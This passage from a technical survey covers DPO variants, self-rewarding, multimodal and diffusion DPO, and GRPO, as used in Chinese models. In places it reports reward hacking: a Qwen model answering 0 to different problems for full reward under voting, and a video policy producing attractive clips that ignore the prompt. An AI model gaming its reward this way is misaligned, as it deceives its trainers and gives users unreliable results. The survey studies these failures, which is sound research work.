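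Small models often can't judge responses accurately enough to improve through self-rewarding. When the Fudan team's self-rewarding Mistral-7B judged responses in writing, it scored about 50% on RewardBench, which explains why its win rate ended where it began. Llama 2 70B, which agreed with people on 79% of pairs, did improve.

Systematic judging errors do more damage than random ones. When the Fudan team applied ordinary self-rewarding to Mistral-7B-Instruct, answers nearly doubled in length and the raw win rate rose from 16% to 28%, but the length-corrected rate fell after the first round. Judges also tend to favour their own outputs. This self-preference matters less when all the candidates come from one model, but if it reflects a bias towards text to which the model assigns high probability, it will still skew the labels towards what the model already tends to write. In Temporal Self-Rewarding,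 it could also lower the scores of the original model's answers.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much labeling error self-rewarding training can tolerate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for safety, flipped some of its self-assigned labels, and used GPT-5 as the reference judge. When the model's labels agreed with GPT-5's on 84.8% of its answers, the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% in three rounds. At 80.6% agreement the share barely changed, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 percentage points. The agreement needed for improvement is much higher than 50% partly because the model labels single answers. Nine in ten answers were good to begin with, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

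The researchers used a control run to separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of the model continuing to judge itself. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell another 12.8 points after the first update when the model kept judging itself, and 0.1 points when they froze the judge. Zhu and colleagues found that the limit varies with the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any interference.

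Voting has a sharper limit because a majority-vote reward drives the policy to certainty in whichever answer it already finds most likely, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves. This helps when the most common answer is right more often than a single sample, but makes things worse on problems like the apple one. The policy can also learn to earn the reward by giving the same answer to different problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions reached the correct result in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer to different problems and received full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar sharp declines under voting, and steadier accuracy when its own method also uses rephrased questions.

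*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, offers a more optimistic theory, in which the reward is the model's own log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the current model, the ideal next policy is proportional to $\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$, so each round shifts probability towards the answers that were already most likely. If $\beta$ is 1 and the model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the likelier answer rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds.

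Their main theorem bounds how often the model remains unsure after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs in each:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{c^{-1/2} + q^{(T-1)/2}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $y_T^*$ is the final model's most probable response, $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its most probable response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest log-probability gap between the two most probable responses. $\kappa_0$ is the average inverse of the starting model's probability for its most probable response, so it is large when those probabilities are low. The conditions for improvement are therefore many pairs, a clearly most probable response to every prompt in every round, and a model class that contains the ideal policy. The second term in the numerator shrinks exponentially, which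 Fu and colleagues interpret as the loop overcoming a poor start.

That interpretation is hard to support because the definition of $c$ includes the starting model. This means $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the second term is never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. More importantly, the bound doesn't measure correctness, so a model that became certain of a wrong answer, such as 94 dollars, would still satisfy the theorem.

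Direct comparisons with an outside judge are more informative. In the CREAM experiments, an outside reward model helped by answer labels brought Llama-2 to 59.4, nine points above CREAM, but brought Llama-3 to 82.1, slightly below CREAM's 83.4. Temporal Self-Rewarding did about as well with the 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J, a separate judging model, as with the trained model's own judgements, and clearly better with the 13-billion-parameter version. A capable model can learn something from its own judgements, but a developer with access to a better judge has little reason to rely on them.

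## Variants for image-reading models and diffusion models

The variants described so far train text-only models. DPO needs changes for models that answer questions about images, because they can learn a preference from the wording of the responses and ignore the picture. It also needs changes for diffusion models, which make images, videos or text by removing noise or filling gaps over many steps. These models can't compute the exact output probabilities that the DPO loss uses.

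### Learning a preference without looking

Adapting the formula to image-reading models is easy. The image $m$ joins the prompt $x$, and the implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,x)}$$

But the loss doesn't make the policy use $m$. Suppose the rejected description of a street mentions a person who isn't there, and the chosen one doesn't. The policy can widen the margin by learning to check the picture for people, or by mentioning people less often whatever the picture shows.

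Most of these methods try to reduce hallucination, which here means describing things that the image doesn't contain. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents HA-DPO. In HA-DPO, an image-reading model describes 2,000 photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed human annotations. GPT-4 compares each description with the annotations and corrects the mistakes, so that the corrected description can serve as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

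At first every chosen response was in GPT-4's style and every rejected one in the model's own, so DPO could tell them apart by style alone. Models trained on such pairs eventually repeated the same word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite both responses, and expanded the set to about 16,000 pairs. The loss adds ordinary fine-tuning on the model's earlier training data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HA\text{-}DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

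They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for MiniGPT-4 and to zero for the other two models they trained. For those two, the loss is plain DPO, and only the data is specific to the method.

| Model | Accuracy on POPE, before and after | Sentences with hallucinations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 51.1 → 86.1 | 47.3 → 44.4 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 88.7 → 89.8 | 51.2 → 49.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.6 → 90.5 | 36.7 → 34.0 |

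The 35-point jump overstates how much the model improved. POPE consists of questions about whether an object is in a picture, and before training MiniGPT-4 answered yes to 98.7% of them, about half the time wrongly. Training corrected this habit, but when the same model described pictures freely, the share of false sentences fell by only three points. Zhao and colleagues also report better general ability, although LLaVA-1.5's score for reasoning about images fell from 356 to 314.

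### Human corrections and dense DPO

In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore asked people to correct the false parts of a response instead of ranking two different ones. The 1,400 corrected responses average 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Each original response and its corrected version differ almost only where the original was wrong, so the policy can gain little by changing style or length.

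Their loss, dense direct preference optimization, is DPO with a different log-probability. With $u$ for the unchanged tokens and $c$ for the corrected ones,

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{dense}}(y \mid m,x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in u} \log \pi(y_t \mid m,x,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in c} \log \pi(y_t \mid m,x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $N = |u| + \gamma|c|$ and $\gamma$ is 5. If five tokens out of 60 are corrections, they carry 31% of the weight, compared with 8% in plain DPO. Dividing by $N$ also shrinks every log-ratio, which acts like a much lower beta and loosens the policy's tie to the reference model.

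The team started from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, and had people check the answers to 146 test questions. Muffin hallucinated in 74.7% of its answers. Fine-tuning on human-labelled questions about images cut this to 65.1%, plain DPO on the corrections to 57.5%, and dense DPO to 55.5%. The new loss accounts for two points of the 19-point drop, or three answers. It reduced errors about position but made errors about number slightly more common. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers.

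The evidence for the corrections themselves is stronger. Yu and colleagues reached about the same hallucination rate with 200 corrections as with ten times as many ordinary rankings from an earlier dataset.

### CHiP and the rejected picture

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, address the neglected picture directly. The first author is at the National University of Singapore, but the corresponding author is at Fudan University in Shanghai, so CHiP counts as a Chinese variant, though only just. Its loss has four terms:

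$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{response}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{segment}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{token}}$$

The response term is plain DPO, the segment term is close to dense DPO, and the token term borrows TDPO's sequential KL. The image term is new to this group of methods. It keeps the chosen response and compares two pictures, the original $m_w$ and a damaged copy $m_l$:

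$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

If the policy makes the response more likely regardless of the picture, both log-ratios rise equally and cancel, so the policy can reduce this term only by reacting to the difference between the pictures.

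The table gives results for LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 5,000 pairs from the RLHF-V project. Object HalBench and AMBER test descriptions of images. Coverage is the share of objects in the image that the model mentions.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses with hallucinations (%) | AMBER, responses with hallucinations (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
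| DPO | 11.0 | 38.9 | 61.0 |
| CHiP | 4.9 | 24.5 | 57.8 |

Coverage fell by three points, so part of the improvement comes from the descriptions mentioning less, but the drop is too small to explain a halving of the errors. Adding only the image term to DPO brought the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 9.8%, and adding only the segment and token terms brought it to 9.2%. The large gain came when Fu and colleagues used all three terms. These differences come from about 300 descriptions.

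The results depend heavily on the type of damaged picture used. Noisy copies gave the 4.9% in the table and cropped ones 5.8%. Black pictures gave 9.4% and unrelated ones 10.9%, no better than leaving out the image term. A policy doesn't need to learn to read a photograph to distinguish it from a black square.

The token term in CHiP's printed formula has the wrong sign. Minimizing the formula encourages drift from the reference model on the rejected response, whereas TDPO discourages it. The code may differ from the formula, and the term has a weight of only 0.1. Removing it raised the hallucination rate by 1.2 points, less than removing either of the other two additions.

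### MPO and long reasoning about images

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, addressed reasoning rather than hallucination with Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a method from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, several Chinese universities and SenseTime. They had noticed that reasoning step by step made many open image-reading models worse. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, InternVL2-8B scored 58.3% when it answered directly and 56.8% when it reasoned first.

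They blame supervised fine-tuning, in which the model always predicts the next token of a correct text and never has to continue from its own mistakes. The longer the answer, the more this matters. Preference training on the model's own solutions should help, but when they ran plain DPO on a large dataset, the model sometimes repeated itself or gave incoherent reasoning. MPO therefore adds two losses to DPO:

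$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{generation}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - \hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{generation}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,x)$$

The quality loss, taken from an earlier method, BCO, compares each response's reward separately with $\delta$, a moving average of recent rewards. The generation loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response.

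The quality loss protects less against likelihood displacement than it seems to. In the first section's example, the chosen and rejected responses had implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3 in one case, and −0.1 and −0.6 in a second case where the chosen response had become less likely. With $\delta$ fixed at zero, the quality loss would push the chosen response up harder in the second case. But if rewards fall by the same amount across the whole dataset, $\delta$ eventually falls with them, and the quality loss becomes the same in both cases. Only the generation loss is still higher in the second case.

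In ablations on M3CoT, a test of reasoning with images, Wang and colleagues compared DPO with a range of alternatives, and almost all beat fine-tuning. Models trained without a generation loss gained little or nothing from reasoning before they answered, but adding that loss improved reasoning in all the DPO variants. Updating the reference model every few steps made reasoning much worse, although many iterative methods replace it between rounds.

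The data pipeline is automatic and has two routes:

- For questions with a known answer, the model writes several solutions. Those that reach the answer can serve as chosen responses, and those that miss it or give no clear answer as rejected ones. This produced about 2.5 million pairs.
- For open questions, the model's own response is the chosen one. The pipeline then deletes the second half and has the model finish it again without seeing the image, which produces the rejected response. This gave about 750,000 pairs.

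The second route suits the problem of models ignoring the picture, because the rejected text is what the model writes without the picture. As with step-level pairs, the first half that both responses share cancels out in the DPO loss. In a separate test, this method cut InternVL2-8B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 18.4% to 7.6%. An older pipeline that checks every claim in a response reached 7.3% but used about 70% more tokens per pair.

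| InternVL2-8B | MathVista, direct answers | MathVista, with reasoning | M3CoT, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the chosen responses | 62.7 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| MPO | 64.5 | 67.0 | 79.2 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize the 8-billion-parameter model's rise from 58.3% to 67.0% on MathVista. When the model is tested with step-by-step reasoning both before and after MPO, the gain is 10.2 points, but fine-tuning on the same chosen responses provides 7.4 of them. MPO's lead over fine-tuning is much larger on M3CoT, though the training data drew on that dataset. The 76-billion-parameter model improved from 67.5% to 70.9% on MathVista. Average scores on text-only tests rose by about a point, so the image training did no general harm. The team released the data and the models, and MPO later became part of the training of other InternVL models.

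### Diffusion models for images

Image diffusion models start from random noise and typically remove it in 20 to 50 steps. Many paths can lead to the same image, and the image's exact probability is a sum over all of them. DPO requires four such probabilities for each preference pair.

Two groups found ways around this in late 2023. Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues at Salesforce and Stanford, adds a random amount of noise to each finished image and asks the model to predict the noise. If $e_\theta$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the squared errors of the policy and the reference model, the loss is

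$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\Big]\right)\right]$$

A model that gives an image a high probability is good at removing noise from it, so the loss uses a lower denoising error in place of a higher log-probability. Suppose the reference model's error is 1.00 on both images, and the policy's is 0.98 on the chosen one and 1.03 on the rejected one. With beta at 20, the margin is 0.5. The loss is an approximation. For example, the derivation in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) treats a factor that varies with the noise level as 1.

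Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, present D3PO, from Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen and the company Parametrix. They treat the removal of noise as a series of decisions, much as TDPO treats the writing of tokens. The state $s_i$ is the prompt and the current noisy image, and the action $a_i$ is the next, slightly cleaner image. The model draws each action from a normal distribution, so the probability of a single step is exact:

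$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^w \mid s_i^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^w \mid s_i^w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^l \mid s_i^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^l \mid s_i^l)}\right)\right]$$

Training on one step at a time also saves memory. The team estimates that each step takes about 6 gigabytes, so applying DPO to a whole path would take more than 100.

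For a normal distribution, the log-ratio is again a difference between squared errors, so the two losses are closely related. Diffusion-DPO makes its noisy images by adding noise to finished pictures, which can come from any source, while D3PO uses the path the model actually took and therefore needs judgments of the model's own fresh samples. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that methods without a reward model also need further human comparisons to score new prompts.

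D3PO assumes that every step towards the preferred image is better than the corresponding step towards the rejected one, so it has the same credit assignment problem as DPO. It also leaves out the normalizing term $Z$, even though $Z$ cancels only at the first step, before the two paths diverge. For text, TDPO accounts for $Z$ with a KL term.

D3PO learned only which of two images scored higher, but it nearly matched methods that used the scores themselves on goals a computer can measure, such as file size or a predicted aesthetic score. In a test of how well images fitted 300 prompts, human judges favoured D3PO's image 55.7% of the time. They chose a reward-weighted method 18.7% of the time, the untrained Stable Diffusion model 14.7%, and a model fine-tuned on preferred images 11%. Yang and colleagues also reduced deformed hands and unsafe pictures using only human labels. They didn't compare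 D3PO with Diffusion-DPO, so these figures don't show which is better.

### Flow-DPO for video

Many newer video models use rectified flow. Training mixes a clean video $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ in proportions $1-t$ and $t$, and the model learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapt Diffusion-DPO to such models in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. The team is from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua and Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator.

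The noise error is $(1-t)^2$ times the velocity error. Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss replaces the noise error with the velocity error and beta with $\beta(1-t)^2$. The new coefficient is a quarter of beta at $t = 0.5$, halfway to pure noise, and 1% of beta at $t = 0.9$. Flow-DPO drops the $(1-t)^2$ factor and keeps beta constant.

To get labels, the team trained a reward model on 182,000 human comparisons of videos from 12 generators. It scores visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. The first three columns below show how often this reward model scored the trained model's video higher than the starting model's, and the last shows results on VBench, a separate test.

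| Method | Visual quality | Motion | Match to prompt | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred videos | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, varying beta | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant beta | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 83.4 |

With the varying beta that follows from the theory, the policy learned to make videos that looked good but did not match the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that the varying beta puts too much emphasis on very noisy videos. This isn't obvious from the formula, because a small beta weakens the gradient as well as the penalty. The argument for a constant beta is therefore mainly experimental.

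The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, which inflates the scores of both versions of Flow-DPO. The better version gained only 0.2 points on VBench. Its videos matched the prompt more closely, but their visual quality was slightly lower. Long training made the videos worse, so the team updated only a small set of added parameters.

Stale data is a problem here too. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), which describes a similar use of DPO in another video model, proposes a reward model that developers keep retraining on new human labels as the policy changes.

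### Diffusion models for text

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model, doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a response made up entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, so there is no simple product of token probabilities to put into DPO. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, replace each log-probability with a lower bound, $B(y)$. To estimate it, they mask a random share of the response, measure how well the model predicts the missing tokens, and average over several tries. The team is mainly from Renmin University in Beijing and Ant Group. The margin becomes

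$$s = \beta\big[B_\theta(y_w) - B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[B_\theta(y_l) - B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

Each pair now depends on four noisy estimates. The noise biases the loss even when the estimates are right on average, because the loss is a curved function of the margin $s$. For example, if the true margin is 2 but the estimate is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the average loss is 0.36 instead of 0.13. The average gradient weight is 0.26 instead of 0.12, so a pair the model has nearly learned gets about twice the weight it should.

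Zhu and colleagues prove that both the distortion and the extra randomness stay small if the variance of $s$ is small. Their method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), reduces it in three ways:

1. **More samples.** Each estimate averages eight masked copies of the response, which makes training about eight times as expensive as using one.
2. **Different masking levels.** Each copy hides a different share of the tokens, because several copies at one level tell the model much the same thing.
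3. **Shared masks.** The policy and the reference model see the same masked copies. They are similar models, so their errors are similar and mostly cancel in the subtraction. If each estimate has a variance of 100 and their correlation is 0.99, the difference has a variance of 2 instead of 200.

The team trained LLaDA on 350,000 pairs. The bottom row leaves out the shared masks.

| Masked copies per estimate | Variance of $s$ | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | Arena-Hard |
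|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, same level | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, different levels | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, different levels (LLaDA 1.5) | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, different levels, separate masks | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

In the table, the variance without shared masks was about a thousand times higher, but the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score was the best of all. Coding scores fell more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes preference training with such noisy estimates as extremely unstable, which seems too strong given these results.

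On the other tests scored in percent, gains ranged from 0.4 points on MATH to 4.0 on IFEval. On MT-bench, which is scored out of ten, the gain was only 0.1. Some of the improvement probably comes from the training pairs, since the team replaced some responses with the output of stronger language models and did not run a comparison that simply fine-tuned LLaDA on the chosen responses. However, sharing masks requires no extra computation and isn't limited to DPO. PPO and GRPO also subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's in their KL penalty, so developers can share masks there too when they train diffusion language models with reinforcement learning.

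## Which methods released models and training libraries use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers were testing their own methods, so technical reports on released models are better evidence of what developers choose when they just want a good model. In 2024 the large Chinese developers mostly used DPO with its original loss. By early 2026 reinforcement learning had replaced DPO in much of this training, and very few of the modified losses had appeared in these reports.

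### DPO in the 2024 models

In January 2024, DeepSeek used DPO as the final training stage for the chat version of its first large model, DeepSeek LLM. DeepSeek had GPT-4 grade answers to 683 Chinese questions on a ten-point scale, and the 67-billion-parameter chat model scored 6.43 without DPO and 6.69 with it. The mathematics score rose from 5.71 to 6.13, but the logic score fell from 5.79 to 5.41.

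*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) compares DPO with PPO on Zhipu AI's GLM models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.37 after fine-tuning, 6.68 after DPO and 6.75 after PPO. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 4.58, 4.80 and 4.90. PPO scored higher than DPO at both sizes, but its lead was smaller than DPO's gain over fine-tuning. Generating responses took more than 80% of PPO's training time, which DPO avoids by using responses prepared in advance. Zhipu still needed a reward model for DPO to pick pairs of responses with clearly different scores.

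Alibaba trained Qwen2 with DPO in two stages, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). The first used a fixed set of pairs, such as correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problem. In the second, the current policy generated several responses to each prompt, and the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest formed the training pair. This second stage is close to standard iterative DPO, and Alibaba reports no change to the loss.

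Alibaba changed the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. Preference training can make a model worse at things it could already do, an effect known as the alignment tax. Alibaba's Online Merging Optimizer limits this by steering each update towards the parameter changes from earlier fine-tuning. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports tests with DPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with each run taking about three hours on 64 H800 GPUs. This report doesn't count the method as a DPO variant because an optimizer can work with any loss.

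Tencent went further in changing the loss. It trained *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), which has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion for each token, with a single stage of DPO that combines fixed preference pairs with pairs generated during training. Tencent added a fine-tuning term to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, and a moving average meant to limit reward hacking (scoring well without really improving). It cites two American reports, on Meta's Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, for similar fine-tuning terms. Tsinghua researchers had published NCA earlier that year to address the same drop in likelihood, but Tencent doesn't mention it in its account of preference training.

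Alibaba's next generation, Qwen2.5, kept the first DPO stage and replaced the second with GRPO. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes about 150,000 DPO training pairs covering mathematics, coding, logic and following instructions. Alibaba used DPO for these tasks because reward models evaluate the responses poorly, but running code or comparing answers can check them. It then used GRPO, with a reward model scoring the responses, to improve qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. Alibaba also included the DPO pairs in the reward model's training data, so they influenced the GRPO stage indirectly.

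Alibaba therefore began to replace DPO before DeepSeek released R1, and it started with the subjective tasks.

### How GRPO works

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and each receives a reward $R_i$. GRPO then measures how far each reward lies from the group's average, in standard deviations:

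$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If the policy tries the apple problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight were right, each right solution would have an advantage of only 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. Rare successes and failures therefore count most. If all eight solutions get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them, which helps explain why Alibaba gave priority to prompts whose responses had widely varying rewards.

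The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good response by more than 20% does not increase the objective further.

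GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward in place of PPO's critic, but it requires many responses to each prompt. In its usual form, it also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it has the same credit assignment problem as DPO.

### DPO and GRPO in one equation

*DeepSeekMath* also places DPO, GRPO and several other methods in a common framework. All of them move the policy along a gradient of the form

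$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} c_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The coefficient $c_t$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability. The original DPO loss sums the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them. In the table, $w$ is DPO's gradient weight, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$.

| Method | Who writes the responses | What judges them | Coefficient on each token |
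|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or other models | Nothing | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | The starting model | An answer check | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | The starting model | A comparison | $\beta w$ if chosen, $-\beta w$ if rejected |
| PPO | The current policy | A reward model | The critic's estimate of the advantage |
| GRPO | The current policy | A reward model or an answer check | $\hat A_i$, plus a KL correction |

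GRPO and DPO are more similar than their formulas make them look. If GRPO samples only two responses and one is right, the right one gets an advantage of 1 and the wrong one gets −1, so GRPO trains on a newly sampled preference pair much as DPO would. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns to rank it correctly. GRPO's coefficients stay the same, but such pairs become rarer as the policy improves.

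With larger groups, GRPO uses every response, while online DPO usually keeps two. In an example from verl-omni's *DPO Training*, a guide to software for training models that handle images and sound, the image model Qwen-Image generates 16 pictures for each of 32 prompts. Online DPO trains on the best and worst picture for each prompt, so it uses 64 of the 512. Each update takes 408 seconds on four H800 GPUs, while offline DPO on 64 responses takes 14 seconds with the same number of GPUs. The offline figure is for a different model, Qwen3-Omni, but most of the gap probably comes from generating and scoring the pictures.

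### Reasoning after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model without fine-tuning it first. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. It began to check its work and try alternatives without seeing examples of either. It also mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to train R1.

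Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes settings for imitating R1-Zero, with 16 solutions per problem and up to 32,768 tokens in each. This requires a lot of sampling, but no preference pairs or trained reward model.

Alibaba used DPO rather than GRPO to train Qwen2.5 on mathematics because reward models were unreliable there. R1-Zero showed that GRPO can instead use a simple answer check as its reward. A developer who has such a check and enough computing power gains little from first turning the results into preference pairs for DPO.

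Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) uses GRPO for mathematics, science, coding and problems that require tools. The model generates 32 responses to each problem and is rewarded for correct ones. Zhipu selects problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solves but stronger models can. It drops the KL penalty to speed up learning, and ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

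Zhipu uses a further round of reinforcement learning for accuracy, style and empathy. This round combines fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges, and uses answers written by human experts as examples of good style. The training pipeline has no DPO stage.

In training GLM-5, Zhipu also addresses one of the problems that led researchers to step-level and token-level variants. When a coding solution contains a mistake that the model later corrects, Zhipu leaves the mistake in the text but excludes it from the fine-tuning loss, so the model can learn the correction without learning to make the mistake. Step-DPO would discard such a solution if it ended in the right answer.

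The second problem is credit for individual tokens. Reinforcement learning on one skill can damage another, so Zhipu ends by training the policy on its own responses, with earlier versions of the model as teachers. Each token's advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token with a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the policy has an advantage of 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the advantage is −1.61. These advantages resemble the token rewards in RTO, which also come from a ratio of two models' probabilities, but they don't require a preference pair. The teacher must already have the skill, so the method can restore abilities more easily than it can create them.

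Some developers kept using preference training for longer. Baidu says on the model page for *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT* that it fine-tuned each ERNIE 4.5 model and then trained it with DPO or "a modified reinforcement learning method named Unified Preference Optimization" (UPO). This is different from Meituan's uncertainty-based method with the same initials, and Baidu's description is too short to tell whether it is a variant of DPO. For the next generation, ERNIE 5.0, Baidu combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning across text, images and other media.

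The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained InternVL3 in 2025 with its MPO method, which combines DPO with two other losses. For InternVL3.5, it used MPO before online reinforcement learning with GSPO. The MPO stage trains offline on preference pairs, which takes less compute than the online stage and prepares the model for it. Hugging Face describes GSPO as a version of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token. The table summarizes these recipes.

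| Model | Date | Preference or reinforcement learning | Change to the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat | January 2024 | DPO | None reported |
| Qwen2 | July 2024 | Offline DPO, then online DPO | None reported |
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | Offline and online DPO together | Added fine-tuning term |
| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | Offline DPO, then GRPO | None reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | GRPO, alternating with fine-tuning | No DPO |
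| ERNIE 4.5 | 2025 | DPO or Baidu's UPO | Unclear for UPO |
| InternVL3.5 | August 2025 | MPO, then GSPO | MPO |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | GRPO, general reinforcement learning, distillation | No DPO |

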